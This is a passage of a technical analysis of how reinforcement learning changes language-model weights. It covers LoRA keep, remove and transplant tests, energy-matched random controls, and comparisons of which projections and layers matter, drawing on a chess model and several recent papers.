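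Much of an adapter's energy can also be unrelated to its particular content. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, studied adapters for Qwen3-8B that encode "skills", which are documents with instructions for a type of task. A separate network generated these adapters from the documents, so they don't come from RL. The weight changes for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy was specific to one skill. When Swadha and colleagues converted each adapter's output directions into words, 40% of the top 40 words appeared in the adapter's own document. This rose to 73% after they subtracted the part that all the adapters share. The shared part may still be necessary for a skill to work, but it does little to identify which skill the adapter holds.

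### Keep, remove and transplant

Researchers can test a part of ΔW by building a hybrid of the two checkpoints. There are three common ways to do it:

1. **Keep.** Start from the earlier checkpoint and add ΔW in the chosen slots only. If the new behaviour appears, the changes in those slots are sufficient for it.
2. **Remove.** Start from the later checkpoint and subtract ΔW in the chosen slots. If the behaviour disappears, those changes are necessary for it.
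3. **Transplant.** Add a single singular direction, σ u vᵀ, from one slot to the earlier checkpoint. This is a keep test on the smallest scale.

The result is easiest to read as a recovery:

recovery = (hybrid's score − score before) / (score after − score before)

The chess model went from 48% to 61% legal moves, so a hybrid with 57% would recover 9 of the 13 points, or 69%.

Removing the change from gate_proj gives the same model as keeping the change only in the other six projections, so one hybrid tests both whether those six are enough and whether the gate_proj change is needed. If the hybrid recovered 69% of the gain, that would show that the other six projections are enough for most of it and that the gate_proj change is needed only for the rest.

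With LoRA, none of this requires building large matrices. Loading the Stage-2 adapter and copying both B and A from Rung-3 into its 40 gate_proj slots keeps only the RL change to gate_proj in the chess model. Copying only one of the two would create a product that neither checkpoint contained. Setting B to zero in the other slots would erase the earlier imitation training as well as the RL change.

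A transplant adds one column to B and one row to A:

B′ = [ B | σu/s ] and A′ = [ A ; vᵀ ]

so that s B′A′ = s BA + σ u vᵀ. The adapter now has rank 17 instead of 16. Software that computes the scale as α/r would reduce every existing part of the adapter by 6%, so α has to increase in the same proportion.

### Why the results need not add up

If the 13-point gain comes from changes in two groups of slots, A and B, the tests can give very different results depending on how the groups interact.

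| How the groups interact | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own part | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Either one is enough | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Both must be present | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

If either group alone is enough to produce the full gain, each keep test preserves all of it, so the two results add up to 200%. Removing either group then loses none of the gain, which makes it look as if neither group matters. Researchers who ran only one kind of test would draw the wrong conclusion in the last two cases.

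Interactions like these are likely in the MLP, because the model multiplies the gate_proj and up_proj outputs together. Suppose corresponding entries in the two outputs are both 1, ignoring SiLU for simplicity, and RL raises each to 2. Together, the changes raise the product from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, but either change alone raises it only to 2, a gain of 1. Testing the gate_proj and up_proj changes separately and then together would reveal such an interaction.

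A removal test can also exaggerate a part's importance. During training, later layers adapted to the changed outputs of earlier ones, so removing one part can give the rest inputs that did not occur in training.

### The right comparison

A hybrid may behave differently simply because something disturbed it. When Kshirsagar replaced Stage-2's latent thoughts with zeros, its false checkmates fell from 19 to 0, as they did after RL, but almost all of its moves became illegal. Counting only false checkmates would therefore make a damaged model look successful.

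The usual control is a random change with the same energy, because otherwise the comparison would mostly show that larger changes have larger effects. For a given slot, the random change keeps the singular values of ΔW and replaces its singular directions with random ones. For a remove test, the control is to remove a different part of ΔW with the same energy. Several random draws show roughly how much the score varies by chance.

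Even this control can be too easy to beat. If half the energy of a slot's inputs lies along one direction, a change that responds to that direction has 2,560 times the average squared effect of one that responds to a random direction among 5,120. The real change would then beat the control because it responds to common inputs, regardless of how it changes the output. A stricter control keeps the input directions and randomizes only the output directions, so the output shifts by the same amount but in random directions instead of the learned ones.

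### The test that the chess study proposes

Kshirsagar suggests adding the top direction of layer 19's down_proj, the matrix with the largest change, to Stage-2 and checking whether more of its moves are legal. The reverse test would be to remove that direction from Rung-3. He ran neither test, so nobody knows yet whether the largest changes in the chess model produce its new behaviour.

The proposed direction accounts for so little of the adapter's energy that a failed transplant would rule out very little. Before testing single directions, it makes sense to run the test suggested earlier, adding all the gate_proj changes to Stage-2, because those changes account for more than half of the energy.

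Recording vᵀx for the layer 19 direction on every answer token would also help. If the value barely varies, the change adds nearly the same vector to the hidden state everywhere. If it peaks where the model is about to claim checkmate, the direction is a much better candidate for the cause.

The usual 100 positions are too few to measure a partial recovery, since even the size of the whole gain is uncertain. With 1,000 positions, Kshirsagar detected a 2.0-point drop in Rung-3's share of legal moves after removing its latent thoughts. The model lost a legal move on 44 positions and gained one on 24, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.021). All the hybrids should also run under the same conditions, because even the unaltered Rung-3 scored differently in different evaluations.

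### Tests on models trained with RL

The best evidence that the largest changes produce the new behaviour comes from Cai and colleagues, who found that keeping only the top direction of the change in each matrix, and amplifying it, reproduces most of the gain from full-parameter RL. This doesn't show that the top direction is necessary. Several other strong directions also improved reasoning by themselves, which fits the case where either of two changes is enough.

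*GRRR* tests parts of the weight change in both SFT and RL. It uses the singular directions of each pretrained matrix to split ΔW into three parts. The reshaping part changes the original singular values, the rotation part connects the original input directions to different output directions, and the routing part contains everything outside the original directions. The routing part is zero for square matrices.

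The tests cover 28 training stages, 11 of SFT and 17 of RL, and each score is the average over five mathematics benchmarks. Training improved the score by at least one point in 25 stages. In 24 of those, removing the reshaping part from every matrix left the score within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's.

This is weaker evidence that reshaping is unimportant than it seems, because even a random change hardly alters the singular values. In a gate_proj matrix of Qwen3-14B, such a change would have less than 0.006% of its energy in the reshaping part. None of the four partial models in *GRRR* omits an equally small random part for comparison. The 4.3-point margin is also so wide that a stage could lose an entire two-point improvement and still fall within it.

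The exception was an SFT stage in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without the reshaping part, its score fell by 20.3 points. The model wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46, and often didn't reach a final answer. This stage also had the most energy in the reshaping part of all the SFT stages, so in this case the part's size hinted at its importance. But the tests don't show which layers or projections matter, because *GRRR* removes the same part from all of them at once.

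In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that much of the benefit of RL can come from the first two tokens of an answer. They forced Olmo-3-7B, an open model by the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3-14B to begin their answers with specific tokens, without changing the models' weights. Starting with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised Olmo's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RL-trained version. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

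GRPO makes the same openings more likely. After 300 steps, the probability of the first token of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also gave the base and RL models identical text and compared their next-token predictions, which differed most at the first two positions and were similar after that. When the Olmo base model continued an opening written by the RL model, it was about as accurate as the RL model.

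Editing the base model's weights to make the cue more likely gave similar gains in accuracy. This edit isn't part of GRPO's weight change, so it doesn't identify which part of ΔW produces the gains. It does show that RL may need to change very little to get most of its benefit. If a small part of ΔW controls the opening, the rest could have far more energy and contribute very little.

Something similar may have happened in the chess model. Kshirsagar found that when Stage-2 falsely claims checkmate, it writes nearly the same sentences on unrelated boards. Pairs of these explanations had an average similarity of 0.68, where 1 means identical text, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real moves. In both examples he prints, the repeated text begins immediately after the model's latent thoughts, with the statement that material is irrelevant because the game is over. RL may only have had to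 make those opening words less likely.

This would be easy to test without changing the weights. Rung-3 could write the first few words of each answer, and Stage-2 could continue from there. If the false checkmates disappeared, the relevant part of ΔW would be whatever changes those first words, and keep tests on their probability could be used to search for it. If Stage-2 returned to the script later in the answer, the cause would have to be broader.

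### Selecting individual weights by size

Verma proposes a test that keeps only the individual weights that moved most. He first looked for weights that had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of their original matrix, but found none in either of his RL runs. He therefore suggests ranking the weights by how far they moved and keeping the top 5%, 10% or 30%. In his account of these weight changes, he describes the experiment as deferred and reports no result.

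Such a test needs a random control with the same energy as the selected weights. If the entries of ΔW follow a normal distribution, the top 5% hold 28% of the energy, the top 10% hold 44% and the top 30% hold 78%. A random 5% of the weights would hold only 5% of the energy, so the top 5% could outperform them just because they contain more of the change. The equal-energy control for the top 5% is a random 28% of the weights.

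Research on model editing gives a reason to doubt that the largest changes produce the new behaviour. The editing method ROME inserts a single fact into a model by changing one MLP matrix. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a learned mask that reverses such edits by switching off selected weights. ROME had made large changes to only 18% of those weights, and the average change at the selected positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. Randomly selected weights would have had about the average change, so the mask disproportionately selected weights with small changes. But if switching off a weight also removes its original value, the mask may be breaking the path that the new fact uses rather than undoing the edit. A calculated edit for one fact may also be organized quite differently from a change that RL built up over hundreds of steps.

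### Tests on supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning has had more detailed tests. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions into its base model, one small component at a time. Each component was either an attention head (its share of q_proj and o_proj) or a single MLP entry (its weights in gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj). Copying an MLP entry's three sets of weights together avoids splitting up changes that only work in combination.

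They found the direction in which an instruction shifts the fine-tuned model's hidden state, then measured how much of this shift each component restored in the base model, rather than scoring the hybrid's answers. The components that restored it were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and later modules turned it into a response. Swapping activations can therefore make a middle-layer component look important even though training stored the new ability in earlier layers. However, restoring this internal signal doesn't guarantee the right answer.

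A model the size of Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads and 696,320 MLP entries, too many to test one by one. Sun and colleagues use an estimate to choose candidates among the MLP entries. If F is the score and θ stands for the weights of a component, then

effect of the component ≈ sum of Δθ × ∂F/∂θ

By this estimate, a small weight change can matter more than a large one. A weight that moved by 0.01 and has a gradient of 1 contributes 0.01. A weight that moved by 0.001 and has a gradient of 50 contributes 0.05, five times as much with a hundredth of the energy.

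The same calculation would suit the chess model, whose weight changes are very small. If F is the log-probability of the first words of a false checkmate claim, computing the gradients once per position would give an estimate for all 280 slots. Keep and remove tests could then focus on the slots with the highest estimates, plus a few slots with large changes but low estimates.

In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to singular directions. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by supervised learning, and used gradients on a small set of examples to estimate how sensitive the loss was to each direction in o_proj and down_proj. They then changed the singular values but not the directions. This improved accuracy by up to 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without further training. The gain suggests that the original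 singular values did not match how useful each direction was.

The control raised and lowered the same number of singular values by the same factors, but chose them at random. This random version sometimes beat the original adapter too. To show that the experimenter found the right directions, a hybrid therefore has to beat random edits as well as its starting point.

In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions a supervised adapter needs. They trained adapters on two 3-billion-parameter models, extracted the adapters' learned output directions, and kept only the top few in each matrix. The best number to keep was always two or four, across three mathematics datasets, both models and two random seeds. But training continued after the cut, so the remaining directions could learn to replace the missing ones.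 The result therefore concerns how many directions are enough to train with, not how many the finished adapter was using.

The projection test involved no retraining. It kept only the part of each trained adapter that lay within a chosen set of output directions. The model kept nearly all of its performance with the learned directions but little with random ones. The random control is weak, because 32 random directions in the Qwen model's 2,048 dimensions would capture under 2% of the change's energy, so the random version failed after losing almost the entire change.

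A better comparison in the same study ranks directions by how much damage removing each one causes. The top 16 or 32 directions did better than random subsets of the same number of learned directions, most clearly for the Qwen model on two of the datasets. This supports the claim that a few directions produce most of the new behaviour, but the directions were ranked by their effect on behaviour, not by their size. Sato and colleagues also report that the most important directions are in late layers, but this was almost inevitable because they put adapters only in the last four layers.

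Results from supervised training also give reason for caution about the MLP. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) presents a method that restores abilities lost in fine-tuning by shrinking the part of the weight change it classifies as noise. In a badly damaged Qwen3.5-4B, repairing only the attention matrices was not enough to restore the lost abilities, and the MLP had to be repaired too. In a mildly damaged Llama model, the choice of matrices to repair made little difference. For every model and task, gate_proj and up_proj contained the most noise.

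Those two matrices are among the largest in the model, so they would probably contain the most noise even if training spread it evenly. Still, a large change in gate_proj can be partly harmful. If the same is true of the chess model, removing some of its gate_proj change could preserve the new behaviour or even raise the share of legal moves.

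## What happens when RL may train only some modules

Researchers run keep and remove tests on a weight change after training. They can also freeze part of the model before training and see whether RL still reaches its usual gain. This shows what the unfrozen matrices can do on their own, which may differ from what they do when every matrix is trained.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, its output is w₁ + 10w₂, and training has to raise that output by 1. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so w₂ moves by 0.099 and w₁ by 0.0099, and w₁ supplies only 1% of the rise. If w₂ is frozen, training can still reach the target by moving w₁ by 1.0, about a hundred times as far as before.

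A failed run can also be misleading. At the same learning rate, training w₁ alone makes about a hundredth of the progress per step, so a short run would make w₁ look useless. Each restricted run therefore needs its own learning rate. A fair comparison between two sets of matrices should also train about the same number of parameters in each. The usual way to do this is to raise the LoRA rank on the smaller set, but raising the rank can itself affect the result. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, GRPO failed outright at rank 256.

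### MLP, attention and mixed sets

The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) come closest to meeting these conditions, because they covered a range of learning rates for every setting. In supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the MLP alone did about as well as adapters on everything, while adapters on attention alone did clearly worse. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128 despite having slightly more trained parameters (about 0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion).

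RL on the MATH dataset produced the same order, with MLP-only adapters matching the full set and attention-only adapters falling behind. Thinking Machines doesn't give parameter counts for these runs, but a shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the attention-only result. In its other RL experiments, rank-1 adapters, with about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. An attention-only adapter has more parameters than that at rank 4 or higher.

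Schulman and his colleagues suggest that matrices with more weights have more influence on how a small amount of training changes the model's outputs. The MLP has about 81% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B's layers, so training it alone would resemble training everything. On this account, the MLP's advantage comes largely from its size, and so does most of its energy share in the chess model.

*PLoP* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2025) complicates the comparison between MLP and attention because it selects sets of projection types that can include both. It chooses them with a score that needs no training. The score is the length of a matrix's output on real inputs divided by the length of its output on random inputs of the same size. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 turns random inputs of length 1 into outputs with a typical length of 2.24. The real input (1, 0) gives an output of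 length 3, so the score is 3/2.24 = 1.34. The real input (0, 1) gives an output of length 1, so the score is 0.45. Hayou and colleagues read a high score as a sign that the matrix already suits the task, so they put adapters on the types with the lowest scores.

In Qwen3-1.7B this led them to v_proj, o_proj and down_proj. They then trained an instruction-tuned version with GRPO on mathematics problems.

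| Adapted projections | Rank | Trained parameters (millions) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before RL) | – | – | 65.5% |
| q, k, v | 16 | 4.58 | 71.5% |
| q, k, v | 25 | 7.17 | 72.1% |
| q, k, gate | 16 | 6.88 | 71.4% |
| v, o, down | 16 | 6.88 | 74.5% |
| v, o, down | 25 | 10.75 | 75.0% |
| gate, up, down | 16 | 11.01 | 73.6% |

Training v, o and down scored 3.1 points higher than training q, k and gate, which have exactly the same number of parameters. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference is suggestive. The 1.4-point lead of v, o and down over the MLP, which has nearly the same number of parameters, could easily be chance. Even the worst set gained 5.9 points, over 60% of the largest gain in the table.

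Two of the three projections in the best set belong to attention. The attention set in the table leaves out o_proj, so its weak result may not apply to adapters on all four attention matrices. The table also has no RL run with all seven projections, so we can't tell from it whether any of these sets reaches the full gain. When Hayou and colleagues used their score to choose layers instead of projection types, the results were inconsistent.

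### How few parameters are enough

The success of rank-1 adapters fits a simple estimate by Thinking Machines. A correct-or-incorrect reward supplies at most one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than a rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters could store. The estimate only concerns capacity, so it doesn't show that training any 3 million parameters would work.

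In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about rank 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier. Every LoRA run covered all seven projections, so the study tests rank but not the choice of modules. The third column below is the plain mean of their six benchmark scores, which differs from the average they printed.

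| Trained parameters | Printed average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| none (before RL) | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| normalization parameters only | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| all weights | 44.9% | 38.8% |

Rank 1 is the weakest LoRA setting in both columns. But in the recalculated column, rank-32 LoRA gained nothing over the starting model, so those results can't show how much rank LoRA needs. Three of the benchmarks also have only 30 problems each. Schulman and his colleagues have stronger evidence that rank 1 can be enough, at least for mathematics. They tuned the learning rate for each rank and started from a base model with more room to improve than the distilled model, which had already learned to reason by imitation.

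In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) restricted training much further. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by changing only 13 numbers. Their method ties each number to a fixed random combination of weights, so changing one number can shift many weights. This restricts the direction of the change more than its location.

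### Choosing individual entries

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) found that training a few thousand randomly chosen numbers is often not enough, even though 13 can be. They put LoRA on all the projections, froze A at its random starting values and trained only k entries of B. This let them vary the location of the trained parameters while keeping their number the same.

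They selected the entries by running about 50 examples through the untrained adapter and recording the gradient of every entry of B. One score is the absolute value of an entry's mean gradient, and the other is its mean squared gradient. An entry with gradients 3, 3, 3 and 3 scores 3 on the first and 9 on the second. An entry with gradients 5, −5, 5 and −5 scores 0 and 25, because its gradients are large but cancel out in the mean. They then trained only the k entries with the highest scores in the whole adapter and kept the rest at zero.

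The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after GRPO, with entries selected by mean gradient. The random and selected sets each have 10,000 entries for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 50,000 for the other four models.

| Model | Before RL | Random entries | Selected entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.6% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
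| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.4% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 56.6% |

In the three Qwen base models, training random entries recovered at most 8% of full LoRA's gain, while training selected entries recovered 82% or more. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 9.5% to 64.2% with selected entries but only to 9.8% with random ones. Such a large gain probably comes partly from learning to give answers in the expected form. The pattern is less clear in the instruction-tuned Llama models, where random entries recovered most of the MATH-500 gain in the 3B model and nearly half in the 8B model, but almost none of the GSM8K gain.

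By contrast, Sehanobish and Lovering find that the choice of entries matters little in SFT. Their explanation is that gradients point in similar directions from step to step under SFT but not under GRPO. In Qwen2.5-7B, gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.85 under SFT and −0.03 under GRPO. Most entries would then move back and forth under GRPO, and only those with a consistent gradient would make progress.

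The contrast is weaker than it looks because SFT hardly improved most of the models. On seven benchmarks, full LoRA raised Qwen2.5-3B from 65.6% to 66.7%, and random entries raised it to 65.8%. These scores are close, but random entries recovered only 18% of the gain. In four of the five models, random entries recovered 18–38% of the gain, while entries selected by mean gradient recovered 55–94%. Random entries did well only in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where they recovered 91% of a 9.4-point gain.

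Results on GPQA Diamond, a harder science benchmark, might even count against the contrast. The text reports that selected entries led by ten points after SFT, but the results table lists 41.1% for random entries and 31.1% for entries selected by squared gradient. If the two columns were accidentally swapped, random entries failed under SFT too.

Gradient size matters as well as consistency. The top 0.05% of entries had 8–15% of the gradient energy, so their typical gradient was 13 to 17 times the average, and changing one of them affects the training objective that many times as much as an equal change elsewhere. Under GRPO the selected entries moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones, yet the random ones barely altered the model's predictions. How far an entry moves is therefore a poor guide to its effect here, and the same can be true in a finished weight difference.

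### Selected entries and the chess model's energy

The locations of the selected entries are almost the reverse of what one would expect from the chess model's energy. B has one row per output, so a projection's share of all B entries equals its width baseline. The ranges below cover the MATH and GSM8K datasets, and the last column repeats the chess model's energy relative to that baseline.

| Projection | Share of B entries | Share of selected entries, 3B | Share of selected entries, 7B | Chess energy ÷ baseline |
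|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 38.4% | 17–28% | 8% | 1.7 |
| up_proj | 38.4% | 16–20% | 9–11% | 0.6 |
| down_proj | 7.1% | 14–19% | 0.1–0.2% | 1.1 |
| q_proj | 7.1% | 2–3% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.8 |
| o_proj | 7.1% | 2–11% | 38–60% | 0.4 |
| k_proj | 0.9% | 6–9% | 2% | 0.7 |
| v_proj | 0.9% | 24–29% | 21–39% | 0.5 |

The selected sets include far more of v_proj and far less of gate_proj than expected from their sizes. In the chess model, gate_proj changed most relative to its output width, and o_proj and v_proj changed least. *PLoP* also ranks v_proj and o_proj among the best places for adapters, using a gradient-free score. The agreement on down_proj is weaker. The preference for it almost disappears at 7B, although Sehanobish and Lovering call it stable across model sizes.

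These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that the chess model's improvement came from v_proj and o_proj. They do suggest an experiment, which is to freeze the Stage-2 adapter and train a new adapter beside it, on gate_proj in one GRPO run and on v_proj and o_proj in another. With rank 16 in the first run and rank 22 in the second, both would train 360,448 parameters per layer. If the second run did at least as well as the first, the large change in gate_proj would be unnecessary for the gain, though it might still have contributed when every projection was trainable.

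Sehanobish and Lovering tested whether ordinary LoRA training uses the entries that their scores select. They took finished adapters trained on all entries and set the top-scoring entries of B back to zero. This reduced accuracy faster than removing random entries in all four combinations of model and dataset. For the 7B model on MATH, where the adapter had added 21.6 points, the gap between the two kinds of removal peaked at 12.2 points. The random sets had the same number of entries but not necessarily the same energy, so part of the gap may come from removing larger changes.

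### Early, middle or late layers

Between 70% and 98% of the selected entries are in layers 0 to 4, but the model's predictions changed most in later layers. Sehanobish and Lovering measured this by applying the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer and comparing the 25 most likely tokens before and after GRPO. The pattern is consistent with later layers amplifying a small early shift. It may also be partly due to the measurement, because the output matrix can't yet turn early hidden states into sensible predictions.

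Early layers may have large gradients on any task because their hidden states are usually smaller. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, and each layer normalizes its input, so the same change has a larger effect in an early layer. Adding a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 10 changes the normalized result about ten times as much as adding it to one of length 100.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on a single transformer layer can match RL on all the weights. Training a layer in the middle of the model gives the largest gains, while training one near the input or output gives much smaller gains. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, tasks, model families and RL algorithms.

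Training only one layer restricts where the weights can change but hardly limits capacity, since a single layer in a model like Qwen3-14B has 330 million weights. If several middle layers can each produce the gain alone, the gain doesn't depend on any particular one of them. An unrestricted run could spread the necessary changes across those layers or make some of them elsewhere in the model. The even spread of the chess model's energy over 40 layers is compatible with both possibilities.

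Freezing one region of a model during RL while training the rest tests whether that region needs to be trained. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) runs this test on models that process images and text, dividing the layers into regions and freezing one at a time. Freezing the late layers substantially reduced performance. Unlike removing a region's weight changes after training, freezing gives the other layers a chance to compensate, so a drop in performance is better evidence that training the region matters.

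These results can differ without contradicting each other because the tests measure different things. Gradient scores identify entries with a large immediate effect, single-layer training identifies layers that are sufficient when trained alone, and freezing identifies layers that the others can't replace. The visual models may also need their late layers for something that text models don't. Running all three tests on one model and one task would show how much of the disagreement remains when those are held fixed. Another useful experiment would be to use gradient scores to select entries only from the middle layers and check whether training them still matches full LoRA.

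### Choosing a region inside each matrix

*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows training in every layer but chooses a region within each matrix. It marks the 20% of weights closest to zero. It also rebuilds the matrix from its strongest singular directions and marks the 20% of positions where the rebuilt values are smallest. Together the two sets cover about 35% of the weights in Qwen3-8B. The method is based on the claim that RL avoids the main singular directions of the pretrained weights.

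*GeoRA* sets all weights outside the marked region to zero and uses the strongest singular directions of the resulting matrix as the starting B and A. It subtracts their product from the frozen weights to keep the model's outputs unchanged. Training then updates both factors, and their product can change every weight in the matrix, so the marked region determines only the adapter's starting point. Because B doesn't start at zero, computing ΔW for such an adapter also requires the starting factors.

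The low-rank methods in the main comparison all use rank 16, which keeps their parameter counts equal. The figures below are mean scores across the four mathematics benchmarks that Zhang, Shi and colleagues report after GRPO. PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest.

| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
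|---|---|---|
| before RL | 26.5% | 16.5% |
| LoRA | 31.4% | 21.7% |
| MiLoRA | 31.9% | 22.4% |
| PiSSA | 32.3% | 23.4% |
| GeoRA | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| all weights | 33.8% | 24.4% |

GeoRA gained about as much as training all the weights, and 2.6 to 2.8 points more than ordinary LoRA. It is less certain how much of this gain comes from the choice of region. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the full method averaged 25.4%. Omitting the mask for small weights lowered the average to 25.1%, and omitting the mask based on singular directions lowered it to 24.4%. These differences are hard to distinguish from chance because each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems.

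PiSSA's result in the *GeoRA* experiments fits poorly with the theory that RL must avoid the strongest directions. PiSSA starts from those directions, yet it beat ordinary LoRA on both models, though it became unstable at high learning rates. Yin and colleagues did see PiSSA collapse to 0.2%, which is consistent with the theory.

Step size could account for the difference. PiSSA splits each singular value evenly between B and A, so a singular value of 50 gives a row of A with length 7.1, compared with about 0.58 in ordinary LoRA. The same step in B then changes the weights 12 times as much. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for all their methods, which may have been too high for PiSSA. This wouldn't explain why MiLoRA, which starts with much smaller factors, also fell to 18.0% in their experiments. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would show whether the starting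 directions caused the drops.
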